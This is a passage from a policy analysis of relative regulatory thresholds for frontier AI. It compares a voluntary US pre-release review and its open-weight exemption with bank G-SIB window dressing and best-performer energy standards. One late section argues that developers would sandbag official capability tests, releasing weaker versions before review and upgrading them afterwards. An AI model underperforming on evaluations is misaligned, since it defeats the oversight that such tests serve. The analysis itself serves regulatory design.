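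How much of its lead A loses to an exempt follower depends on how the follower catches up. Suppose an open-weight developer normally matches A's model 120 days after release, and the review delays A's release by 30 days. If the follower works by copying A's public model, it can't start until A releases, so it is also delayed by 30 days and A keeps its 120-day lead. If the follower relies on its own research, it arrives on the same date as before and A's lead falls by a quarter, to 90 days. The evidence of distillation therefore weakens the complaint that the review helps Chinese companies take the market, because the more they rely on copying, the less they gain from the review.

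The delay from the review may also be shorter than it looks, since the government can run its tests while developers do their own pre-release testing. So far, uncertainty about the rules may have delayed releases more than the review itself. Ramkumar reports that OpenAI delayed its latest class of tools while the administration completed the framework.

### The dispute over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption worry most about competition. A few days before the August meeting, Trump told reporters that he did not want restrictions to put the United States behind China, according to The Standard. If American open-weight developers had to wait for a review while Chinese ones did not, customers might turn to the Chinese models.

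Many American developers already use open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026 these models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens in American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different models. The figure covers only that service and leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. US models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, told the House committees that they choose models by performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

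A voluntary review of up to 30 days changes none of those four. It would delay an American open-weight model by at most a month, a small handicap compared with a 30-to-1 price difference. The figures support the committees' call for a better American alternative more than they support leaving that alternative untested.

Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes the committees' proposal for a national initiative that would give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Lawful access sounds like permission to distill those models. The government would then be helping to build a fast follower from the models it reviews, and the reported framework would exempt the follower from review. The shared evaluation facilities could fill this gap if developers had to use them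 before publishing.

A second argument is that defenders need open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says they help strengthen AI's security, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, sees a "tremendous role" for them. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers to search its software for flaws without sending sensitive data to anyone. The June order is meant to meet part of this need in another way, by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Attackers can download the same open models. Whether defenders benefit more than attackers depends on how quickly they repair the flaws they find, and a small utility may take months.

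The limits of enforcement are a better reason to exempt *Chinese* models, because the US government has no practical way to make Moonshot hand over a model 30 days early or delay its release. But exempting a model from review before release is no reason to skip testing it afterward. The government can download the model on the day of release without Moonshot's permission, run the classified benchmark to find out what the model does, and warn the people who run important networks.

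The same argument doesn't work for American open-weight developers. Nvidia and Meta attended the August meeting and could submit a model as easily as Google can. A check before release also matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Ramkumar mentions that Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down, but nobody can recall published weights, so a finding can keep an open-weight model out of attackers' hands only during the month before release.

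The exemption can also treat models with the same abilities differently. Anysphere built a proprietary coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If a model built this way had state-of-the-art hacking skills, the framework would presumably cover it as a closed American product, while the Chinese model that most of those skills came from would stay exempt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. His company competes with the exempt developers and would gain if they had to wait too, but that doesn't weaken the argument about irreversible releases. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote that a voluntary framework for closed models only "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, and that the country lacks a predictable process set out in law. Cairncross has responded to proposals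 for regulation by saying that a formal regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a reason to let officials update the tests quickly, but it doesn't affect whether the tests should include open models.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Secrecy may turn the review into such a moat, even though it applies only to the biggest closed developers. More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework, Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had previewed it with a selected group of companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Open-weight developers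 may not care, since the rules don't apply to them, but a small company with a promising closed model can't tell whether to plan for an extra month before release, while its larger rivals can.

On balance, it makes sense to exempt Chinese models from review before release, because reviewing them is unworkable. The case for exempting American open-weight models that reach the same level of hacking ability is weak, because a voluntary review would place little burden on their developers and would come at the last moment when the result could matter.

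### Changes up to December

The White House has since added a second set of promises that applies to named companies. On 29 September Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a one-page accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) discusses alongside the June order. The accord includes companies that the August framework may not cover, and its list of signatories doesn't change when a rival releases a new model. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

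Congress may go further after Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI bill that has not passed, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models.

The House committees want to restrict the users of exempt models. They recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems. Such bans reduce what a follower can earn in the United States without requiring the government to decide how close the follower is to the leader, but they can't stop an attacker from downloading its model.

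Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". It said so during a congressional investigation, and its new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so its statement is poor evidence of how customers in general would respond to a ban.

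## Bank capital surcharges based on relative size

Since 2016, the world's largest banks have faced requirements that depend on their size relative to other banks, and supervisors' quarterly data show how they respond. The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that sets international standards. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee designed a way to identify the banks whose failure would most damage the world economy. It calls them global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. These banks must finance more of their business with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to.

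### How the score works

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out the method. The Committee collects data from a sample of banks: the 75 largest in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs, and any others that national supervisors add. Each bank reports 13 indicators in five categories, which are its size, its links with other financial firms, its activity across borders, its complexity, and how hard its services would be to replace. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount $x$ by the total for the whole sample, $T$:

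$$\text{indicator score} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{x}{T}.$$

A bank with 3% of the sample's total for an indicator scores 300 points on it. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, giving two of them lower weights, and then averages the five categories. It caps the category for hard-to-replace services at 500 points because it found that the category counted for more than intended.

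The table uses an invented bank from an earlier edition of the Basel Committee's rules, which had 12 indicators. The bank's exposures are €2,000 billion out of a sample total of €80,000 billion, so it scores 250 for size. The last column shows its scores if other banks' growth raises every total by half while the bank stays the same.

| Category | Starting score | After other banks grow |
|---|---|---|
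| Size | 250 | 167 |
| Links with financial firms | 208 | 139 |
| Hard-to-replace services | 500 (capped) | 500 (capped) |
| Complexity | 392 | 261 |
| Cross-border activity | 63 | 42 |
| Final score | 283 | 222 |

A bank with a score of 130 or more is a G-SIB. The Committee sorts G-SIBs into buckets 100 points wide, each with a higher capital surcharge than the one below. The surcharge is 1% of risk-weighted assets (assets counted more heavily the riskier they are) for scores from 130 to 229, and 1.5% for scores from 230 to 329. The invented bank's surcharge falls from 1.5% to 1% because its rivals grew. If it had €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, its required capital would fall by €4 billion.

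This is a relative trigger, but it differs from both designs in the five-developer example. It compares each bank with the sample total instead of with the leader, and it doesn't limit how many banks it covers. If the sample were 75 equal banks, each would score 133 and all would be G-SIBs. The Basel Committee fixed the cut-off and the bucket boundaries at the end of 2012, so only the banks' shares change.

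### Shrinking for the reporting date

Most of the indicators are measured only on the last day of a bank's financial year. Ten of the original 12 were, and they made up nearly 87% of the score, according to Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik's *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (2021). A bank can therefore shrink in late December, report a low score, and grow again in January, a practice known as window dressing.

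Banks can easily shrink some activities for a few days, including repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, one party sells a security and agrees to buy it back, usually the next day. A bank that doesn't renew its repos on 30 December has a smaller balance sheet on 31 December, with fewer links to other financial firms and often fewer cross-border claims.

The first detailed evidence came from *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019), which used supervisory data on 97 euro area banks from late 2014 to the end of 2017. Eight were G-SIBs, 14 were not G-SIBs but had to report their indicators, and 75 did not take part in the exercise. With these data, the researchers could estimate each bank's score every quarter and compare the fourth-quarter change across the three groups.

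At year-end, the scores of banks outside the exercise fell by only 0.3 points. Banks that had to report cut their scores by 3.1 points more than that, and G-SIBs cut theirs by another 8.2 points. In total, a G-SIB's score fell by 11.6 points, more than a tenth of the width of a bucket.

Garcia and colleagues used a larger sample of 166 banks in the European Union, from the end of 2014 to early 2020, and could estimate all ten year-end indicators. They found an average fall of nearly 20 points for G-SIBs, and of more than 70 for some. They calculate that without window dressing, ten banks would have been in a higher bucket in at least one year, and three more would have joined the list of G-SIBs. Window dressing saved these 13 banks about €31 billion of capital.

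These figures depend on what banks outside the EU did, which the researchers couldn't observe. If those banks also shrank in December, the sample totals fell and the European banks' true scores were higher than estimated. Garcia and colleagues tried several assumptions about those banks and found that several European G-SIBs shrank enough to reach a lower bucket even if window dressing was widespread elsewhere. The estimates might also be too low, because shrinking that happens at every quarter-end doesn't show up when one quarter-end is compared with another.

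### Taxes, levies and other explanations

Banks have other reasons to look small on 31 December. Several European countries base bank levies on year-end balance sheets, and so does the Single Resolution Fund, which collects money from banks to deal with failing ones. Contributions to deposit insurance may have a similar effect. A bank may also shrink at the end of the year because its customers want to hold cash.

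The comparison with smaller banks removes part of this problem, since many of them face the same levies and have customers with the same habits. But large banks may find it easier to shrink. Behn and colleagues looked at banks whose score in the previous year was within 20 or 30 points of a bucket boundary. A few points matter more to these banks, while a levy on the balance sheet gives them no more reason to shrink than other banks. The banks near a boundary cut their scores by about 8 points more than other reporting banks. The sample is small, though, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeated the test on the eight G-SIBs.

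EU countries can impose their own surcharge on banks that matter to the domestic economy, and it replaces the G-SIB surcharge if it is at least as high. A bank with a national surcharge that high can't reduce its requirement by cutting its G-SIB score. Garcia and colleagues found that these banks behaved no differently at year-end from reporting banks that weren't G-SIBs, while G-SIBs short of capital shrank more than other G-SIBs. Only a handful of banks had a high enough national surcharge, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Still, a tax or a customer's preference for cash seems unlikely to explain this pattern.

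Window dressing probably explains only part of the December fall. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*, the Committee's research attributes about half of the year-end contractions it observed to window dressing by G-SIBs. The trade associations GFMA, IIF and ISDA replied that they did not find the evidence robust. If the rules changed, their members would have to report more data and might need more capital. The European results are consistent enough that the dispute is mostly about the size of the effect.

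There is much less evidence on which banks the surcharge covers than on its size. Most of the affected banks were already G-SIBs and remained on the list with a lower surcharge. Only three banks seem to have stayed off the list through window dressing.

### When rivals shrink

Because the score is relative, one bank's window dressing raises the other banks' scores. Suppose a bank scores 225, just below the boundary at 230, and all the other banks in the sample cut their reported activity by 5% in December. The bank's share of the total rises, which lifts its score to 237, and it needs more capital even though its own activity hasn't changed. It would have to cut its reported activity too to stay in its bucket. Garcia and colleagues note that window dressing by peers strengthens a bank's incentive to do the same.

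Naylor et al. (2024) add that window dressing by a few banks can lead supervisors to misidentify G-SIBs and put the extra capital in the wrong places, so that a bank that doesn't window-dress ends up with a surcharge meant for a riskier one. The Basel Committee has pointed out that even correcting one bank's data changes every bank's score, though such corrections have typically been too small to move any bank to another bucket.

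Nobody has measured how much of banks' window dressing is a reaction to rivals. Any one bank has little effect on its rivals' scores, because the total covers at least 75 banks. If a bank with 4% of the total cuts its activity by 10%, a rival's score of 225 rises by about one point. Rivals face strong pressure only when many banks shrink at once, which a common reporting date makes more likely.

### The US version with fixed coefficients

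The United States gives each G-SIB two scores. Method 1 follows the Basel formula and decides which banks are G-SIBs. Method 2 drops the category for hard-to-replace services and instead counts a bank's reliance on short-term wholesale funding, money borrowed for short periods from investors who may withdraw it in a crisis. It also multiplies each of the other indicators by a fixed coefficient instead of dividing it by the sample total. If $w$ is an indicator's weight and $c$ is the coefficient, the difference is

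$$\text{method 1: } 10{,}000 \times w\,\frac{x}{T}, \qquad \text{method 2: } c\,x.$$

A bank's surcharge is the higher of the two results. Berry, Khan and Rezende report in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (2021) that method 2 has always given every US G-SIB a surcharge at least as high as method 1. So in practice the fixed score sets the size of the surcharge, and the relative score only determines which banks are subject to it.

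The consultancy Forvis Mazars explains that the Federal Reserve chose fixed coefficients in 2015 to give banks more certainty about how they could reduce their surcharges. Under method 1, a bank can sell a business without lowering its score if other banks shrink too. The table compares the formulas for a hypothetical bank that starts with a score of 200 under each. In the last column, the coefficients fall as the economy grows, as the Federal Reserve proposed in 2026.

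| What happens | Share of total | Fixed coefficients | Coefficients indexed to the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The economy and all banks grow 10% | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| The economy and all other banks grow 10% | 182 | 200 | 182 |
| All other banks shrink 10% at year-end | 222 | 200 | 200 |
| This bank shrinks 10% at year-end | 180 | 180 | 180 |

Fixed coefficients protect a bank from its rivals' window dressing, but they don't discourage the bank from doing it too. Berry and colleagues, all current or former Federal Reserve staff, compared the eight US G-SIBs with 19 other large banks between 2013 and 2020. At year-end, the G-SIBs' relative scores fell by about 3% compared with the other banks' scores, and their fixed-coefficient scores fell by 4% to 5%. A 4.4% fall is enough to move a bank whose method 2 score was between 530 and 554 early in the year into the next bucket down, which cuts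 its surcharge from 3% to 2.5%.

Nearly all of the measurable fall came from one indicator, the face value of derivatives that banks trade directly with each other or through a clearing house. Suppose a bank has swaps with a face value of $100 billion that pay out if interest rates rise, and $90 billion of otherwise identical swaps that pay out if rates fall. The two positions mostly cancel out, but the indicator counts $190 billion. If the bank and its trading partners replace them with one swap of $10 billion, its exposure to interest rates stays the same and the indicator falls by 95%. Banks call this *compression*. At year-end the G-SIBs' derivatives fell by about 12% compared with those of other banks.

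Berry and colleagues also checked for this pattern before the surcharge, using interest-rate swap data going back to 2004. The extra fall at year-end appeared only after the Federal Reserve adopted the rule in 2015, and it grew as the surcharge was phased in. When each year is taken separately, the fall was statistically significant only in 2018 and 2019. A long-standing habit or tax can't easily explain that timing.

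Another of their tests is less convincing. They expected indicators measured as averages to fall less than those measured at year-end. The averaged indicators showed no significant fall, but neither did most of the year-end ones. With only eight G-SIBs, the test can't show whether averaging made a difference.

US banks window-dressed too, although a fixed formula set their surcharge, so the behaviour does not depend on comparing banks with each other. It requires a duty that increases in steps, a known reporting date, and a cheap way to look smaller on that date. The relative formula (method 1) adds pressure from rivals, but the fixed formula may make window dressing easier in one way. A bank that knows exactly how each transaction affects its score can aim just below a boundary, while a bank under method 1 needs a margin in case its rivals shrink more than expected.

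The studies cannot show which formula leads to more window dressing overall, because European and US banks also face different rules in other areas, such as the leverage ratio, which limits a bank's borrowing. European banks reported its value at the end of each quarter, while US banks reported a daily average, so European banks had another reason to stop their repos at the end of a quarter.

US banks also made changes that lasted beyond December. Once the surcharge applied, their derivatives fell by a little under a third compared with other banks', although there is little data from before the rule for comparison. The Federal Reserve intended some of this response, because it wanted banks to become less important to the financial system. Compression, which removes redundant contracts, may be useful in itself but does little to reduce the damage if a bank fails.

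The US data contain almost no evidence on whether banks try to escape coverage. The lowest score of any G-SIB was more than twice the highest score of any other bank in the sample, so no bank was close enough to the coverage line to cross it by window dressing.

### When growth alone raises the score

Because the coefficients are fixed, every bank's method 2 score roughly doubles if prices, wages and lending all double, even though no bank has become more important. The Bank Policy Institute and Financial Services Forum (2026), two lobby groups, complained to the Federal Reserve in June that the coefficients had never accounted for more than a decade of growth. The Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* reports that the economy has grown 91% in nominal terms, which include inflation, since the end of 2012.

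In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed adjusting the coefficients each year for economic growth and inflation. It would first divide most of them by 1.2 to correct for past changes. The Forum wants to divide them by 1.91 to account for all the growth since 2012. Excluding the short-term funding component, a score of 600 would fall to 500 under the Federal Reserve's proposal and to 314 under the Forum's.

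Future adjustments could matter more than the initial cut, which lowers the coefficients by 17%. *Surcharge of the light-touch brigade*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, calculates that indexing since 2015 would have lowered the coefficients by 39.4% by 2025.

The banks would gain from a lower surcharge, but their complaint about the formula is reasonable, because the damage from a bank's failure depends partly on the bank's size relative to the economy. Indexing accounts for this without letting rivals affect a bank's score, as the table's last column shows. A bank's score still rises if the bank grows faster than the economy.

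A fixed compute threshold for AI also catches more models every year, and a legislator could copy the banking solution by indexing the threshold to a published figure that no developer controls, such as the price of computing. The argument for indexing is weaker for AI, though, because a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when computing gets cheaper, whereas a bank with $1 trillion of assets matters less in an economy twice the size.

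### Measuring the whole year

A regulator can discourage window dressing by measuring banks on more than one day. The Basel Committee's consultation paper *Global systemically important banks* (March 2024) proposed using full-year averages for all the indicators that are now measured on a single day. The Committee favoured daily averages but also asked for views on using month-end and quarter-end values.

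The choice between them makes a large difference. Suppose a bank can cut an indicator by 20% for ten days at a time. The table shows how much its reported figure falls if it does so only in late December, and if it does so at the end of every quarter.

| What the bank reports | Late December only | End of every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | 20% | 20% |
| Average of quarter-end values | 5% | 20% |
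| Average of month-end values | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Daily average | 0.5% | 2.2% |

Quarter-end averages keep a bank from getting the full reduction in its measured size by shrinking only at year-end, but it can still do so by shrinking at the end of every quarter. With daily averages, the bank gets credit only for the days when it is smaller, so it has to give up business all year to get the full reduction.

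Some evidence suggests that averaging reduces window dressing. Garcia and colleagues cite research on US banks in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that a switch towards quarterly averages removed much of the window dressing of capital ratios. Behn and colleagues point to repo markets, where year-end and quarter-end shrinking is much more common in Europe, which uses a snapshot leverage ratio, than in countries that use averages.

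Reporting averages costs banks more, and some assets are hard to value every day because they rarely trade. The Basel Committee considered allowing less frequent averages for such indicators or for smaller banks. It also warned that exceptions could shift window dressing to the indicators with the laxest measurement. This seems likely, because US banks already concentrate their window dressing on the indicator that is cheapest to reduce.

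The Basel Committee planned to start using averages in January 2027, after a trial year in 2026. It lists the consultation as closed, but its November 2025 assessment still used year-end figures. In the Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2023), the version of the score rules due to take effect in January 2027 lists amendments up to November 2023 and none on averaging, so the planned start looks unlikely. The Federal Reserve included averaging for some indicators in its 2026 proposal. In the Financial Services Forum's *Financial Trade Associations Support Effort to Improve GSIB Surcharge*, US banking groups said that more frequent averaging must bring a matching benefit for financial stability.

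### What applies to AI developers

Banks respond most when they are near a boundary, as the condition for holding back predicts, and they choose the response that costs them least. Compression lowers a bank's score while barely changing its business. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is sandbagging on the official test, and the banking evidence supports the earlier inference that developers would try this before selling a weaker product.

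The timing of measurement should matter for AI too. If a regulator tests a model only once, before release, a developer can submit a weaker version and improve it a month later with further training or better tools. The equivalent of a daily average would be repeated, unannounced tests of the version customers are using. For a closed model, this requires continued access, which the Commission can demand under the EU's AI Act. The voluntary US review covers only the period before release.

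However, bank data are more reliable than most measurements of AI. The face value of a swap is written in a contract, auditors check the accounts, and national authorities validate the figures before the Committee uses them. Banks window-dress mostly through real transactions, even if they reverse them in January. Developers can influence a capability score without any transaction that an auditor could trace, so banks' window dressing may understate how much developers would distort their scores under a capability test.

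Training compute is harder to reduce at short notice than a bank's repos. A bank can cut its repos by 5% for a week, but a developer cannot undo part of a finished training run. It would have to choose a smaller run months in advance.

A leading developer also has much more influence over a relative line than a leading bank. If a bank with 4% of the sample total grows by 10%, a rival's score falls only from 250 to 249. Under the distance rule in the five-developer example, A's new model alone freed B from its duties. A regulator could reduce this influence by comparing each developer with the total or average of a larger group. But few developers are near the frontier, so each would still have more weight than a bank.

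Finally, banks change rank slowly. The list of US G-SIBs stayed the same throughout the period that Berry and colleagues studied, while the lead in AI typically changes after about seven weeks. A bank near a boundary can estimate next year's total from this year's, and it has little reason to expect its rivals to outgrow it within months. An AI developer just above a relative threshold may expect its rivals to do so. Banking therefore provides no real test of the incentive to delay a release until the leader moves on.

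## Energy and pollution standards set by the best performer

Some rules on appliances and factories base the standard for all firms on the best performer. In banking, by contrast, rivals can change how much capital a bank needs, but no single bank sets the standard for the rest. When a requirement is indexed to the best performer, that firm could push the standard up to burden its rivals, or hold back to keep it low.

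### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan has had efficiency standards for appliances since 1980, but officials seldom revised the early ones and mostly negotiated them with industry, according to *Assessment of the Japanese Energy Efficiency Standards Program*. In 1998 the government changed the law and introduced the Top Runner programme. Officials find the most efficient product on the market in each category, add an allowance for expected technical progress, and make the result the target for a later year. According to Japan's energy conservation centre (ECCJ 2006), they consider makers' development schedules and the prospects for new technology when choosing the year.

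Each maker's products in a category have to meet the target on average, weighted by sales. Suppose the best refrigerator uses 400 kilowatt-hours a year and officials expect a further 5% improvement, so the target is 380. A maker that sells 60% of its refrigerators at 360 and 40% at 410 averages 380 and complies. The International Energy Agency's summary, *Top Runner Programme*, explains that averaging lets makers keep some less efficient products on sale. The government can publicly name makers that miss a target, order them to comply, and fine them. Slides prepared for APEC, the Asia-Pacific trade forum, put the maximum fine at about a million yen, so bad publicity is presumably the bigger threat. *Japan’s Top Runner Programme* reports that the government has never had to act, because makers have met or beaten their targets.

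Manufacturers often beat the Top Runner targets by a wide margin. The table shows the improvements over six or seven years, starting in 1997 or 1998, from ECCJ's *Top Runner Program Outcomes* (2006).

| Product | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 30.5% | 55.2% |

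The average television's electricity use fell from 140 kilowatt-hours a year in 1997 to 104 in 2003, below the 117 officials had expected. ECCJ credits the makers' efforts and concludes that the standard works. But there is no comparison with a similar market that lacked the standard, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The wide margins could also mean that the targets were too easy, either because officials underestimated progress or because makers held back their best technology while officials set the targets.

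Nakaizumi (2021) found that products bunch at the Top Runner threshold, and attributed this to the eco-label, which changes colour there. Once a product has the better colour, improving it slightly further gains the maker nothing more from the label.

### Why a leader might hold back

The incentive to hold back is an old problem in economics, known as the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, a factory that met or exceeded its plan got a higher target for later years, which gave its manager a reason to do less now, as Bhaskar (2014) recounts. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned this into a mathematical problem in which an enterprise weighs the reward for good performance today against harder targets later. In its simplest form, if better performance earns $g$ now and the harder target costs $h$ later, the enterprise holds back when

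$$\delta h > g,$$

where $\delta$ is the value it places today on a dollar earned later.

A producer benefits from holding back only if its own performance affects its target and it expects a harder target to hurt it. A factory with its own plan easily meets the first condition. Under Top Runner, a manufacturer gains nothing by holding back if a rival releases a better product before officials set the target. The incentive to hold back is therefore strongest when one manufacturer is clearly ahead, or when several have the same reason to wait.

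*On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015) models a rule like Top Runner with two firms and two periods. Both firms have the same costs, but one sells a more efficient appliance. In the second period, neither firm may sell an appliance less efficient than the more efficient one from the first. The table applies the paper's formulas to invented values.

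| | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each period without a standard | 80 | 20 | 27 | 27 |
| First period, with a standard to come | 50 | 10 | 32 | 8 |
| Second period, under the standard | 90 | 50 | 8 | 32 |

Suppose both firms ignored the coming standard and sold their usual products in the first period. The follower would then have to raise its appliance's efficiency from 20 to 80. Because the two appliances would be so similar, the firms would have to compete on price. The leader would move up to 100 to make its appliance more distinct, but would still earn only 1. By selling an appliance at 50 in the first period, the leader keeps the later standard low enough for the two products to differ more in efficiency.

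With the standard, each firm earns 40 over both periods instead of 54. The average efficiency of the appliances sold is 50 either way, because the progress that the standard forces in the second period only makes up for the delay in the first. Buyers still gain because prices fall. The exact cancellation depends on the model's assumptions, such as every consumer buying one appliance in each period whatever the price. The model also leaves out the allowance for expected progress, which could offset some of the leader's restraint.

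Carmakers seem to have held back in a similar way in the 1970s. They told the US government that they could not meet new emission limits, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the deadlines. Two months later, a major manufacturer announced that it could meet the limits.

### What television makers did

That example comes from *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018), which looked for the same behaviour among Japanese television makers using sales data on 854 models from April 2008 to March 2012. Officials settled the 2012 target around February 2009, basing it on the most efficient sets on sale up to then. The efficiency of the best new models then jumped, as would be expected if makers had been waiting for the target to be set.

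The jump appeared only among full-HD televisions, not lower-resolution ones, which makes some other explanations less likely. For example, many Japanese households move and buy televisions in March, but launches timed for that season should have affected both types.

Efficient sets may have become cheaper to build, so a jump alone can't show why makers waited. Amano and Ohashi therefore estimated what buyers would pay and what sets cost to make, and simulated the choices of the six manufacturers that sold 97% of televisions. In the full-HD categories, all six offered less efficient sets before the target was fixed than they would have if the target had not depended on what they offered. In the lower-resolution categories, a few efficient makers released the best sets they could with or without the rule.

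The result depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation treats the target as a minimum for every set. The law required only an average, but makers sold very few sets below the target as the deadline approached. The simulation also assumes that each maker expected its rivals' products to stay the same until officials set the target. Even so, the timing of the jump and the simulation both suggest that makers of full-HD sets held back.

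### When a leader pushes the standard up

A leading firm can also gain from a stricter standard if the standard raises its rivals' costs by enough more than its own. Salop and Scheffman developed this idea, called *raising rivals' costs*, for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. They suggested that a firm might encourage regulation for this reason.

A small example shows how much more a rival has to pay. A and B make identical goods, and each decides how many to produce. The price is $100 minus one dollar for every unit they sell between them. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are their costs per unit, A's profit is

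$$\pi_A = \frac{(100 - 2c_A + c_B)^2}{9}.$$

A therefore gains from a standard only if it raises B's unit cost by more than twice as much as it raises A's. In the table, both unit costs start at $10.

| Rise in A's cost | Rise in B's cost | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| 3 | 3 | 841 | 841 |
| 3 | 6 | 900 | 729 |
| 3 | 9 | 961 | 625 |

The factor of two is specific to this kind of market, and other forms of competition would give a different factor. But it shows that a firm only slightly better than its rival at meeting a standard would not profit from a stricter one.

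The profit formula comes from *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), which puts both incentives into one model. A regulator announces a pollution standard, firms invest in cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they achieved. A monopolist invests nothing, because any success would bring a stricter standard. In that case, the regulator gets 83% of the possible benefit to society, compared with 98% if it could promise never to revise the standard. With two equal firms, it gets 99% even without such a promise, because if one firm held back, the other could innovate and gain an advantage over it through the stricter standard.

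Copying weakens this effect. When 40% of each firm's technology also reaches its rival, investment falls by half, and at 80% both firms stop investing. The effect of a cost difference depends on its size. If B's compliance costs are slightly higher than A's, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep B competitive, so A has little to gain from innovating more. If they are much higher, A invests heavily and may drive B out of the market. If they are higher still, the regulator abandons the standard. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the functions and numbers chosen.

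Some companies have stood to gain from stricter standards. Whirlpool invested in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules, and an executive at its competitor Maytag said Maytag saw regulation as a competitive advantage. The oil company Unocal researched cleaner petrol while California was writing a standard for it. In 1991 Unocal showed the state's regulator that certain changes to petrol would cut emissions fairly cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from other refiners.

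Unocal influenced the standard by choosing what to tell the regulator. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, finds that companies sometimes seek stricter standards for their own products and use the scientific information they provide to get them.

The television study found no such incentive. Amano and Ohashi simulated a standard 10% stricter than the real one. The makers of the most efficient sets lost an average of $19 million a year in a typical lower-resolution category and $6 million in a full-HD one. When the simulation exempted each of these makers and applied the stricter standard only to its rivals, the exempt maker still lost slightly, because its rivals now sold efficient sets at fairly low prices and took some of its customers. Because the makers' costs were so similar, the stricter standard did not hurt rivals more than it helped them compete.

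### The Clean Air Act's best 12 percent

The US Clean Air Act bases its limits for hazardous air pollutants on what the best-performing factories already achieve. Congress had previously told the EPA to base limits on health effects, but uncertainty about which pollutants were dangerous made that difficult, according to a court opinion on FindLaw. Now, in a category with at least 30 existing sources, such as a type of kiln, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%. A new source must do at least as well as the best similar one.

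The Act's minimum is called a "floor", but it is indexed to what others achieve rather than fixed. The EPA may set a stricter limit after considering cost, but it may not set a weaker one, "regardless of cost or other considerations", in the words of another opinion on FindLaw.

Suppose there are 50 kilns, and the best six emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product. The floor is the average of those six, 4 grams. If the cleanest kiln had emitted 1 gram instead of 2, the floor would have been 3.8. Under a rule based on the single best kiln, the limit would have halved, from 2 grams to 1. Averaging gives each leader less influence over the standard, and so less reason to hold back or push ahead in order to change it. New kilns have to match the single best kiln, a stricter standard that protects existing plants from newcomers. Puller cites earlier research showing that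 established firms can profit from environmental rules that keep others out.

Methods for choosing the best performers have been challenged in court. The D.C. Circuit's *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001) concerned limits for plants that burn hazardous waste. According to a later opinion on FindLaw, the EPA found the best 12% of plants, identified the control technology that the median plant in that group used, and based the limit on the worst performer with the same technology. In the kiln example, if the median kiln uses a certain filter and the worst kiln with that filter emits 12 grams, the limit would be 12 instead of 4. The court rejected this approach because the law requires a floor that reflects what the best plants achieve, and their results can depend on more than the equipment they install.

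The EPA also calculates the floor only from plants for which it has emissions data, so an exceptionally clean plant that nobody has measured does not make the standard stricter.

### Safeguards as the standard for AI

The EU's Code of Practice sets this kind of requirement by asking developers for evaluations that are at least "state of the art". A leading AI developer could respond like the television makers or like Unocal.

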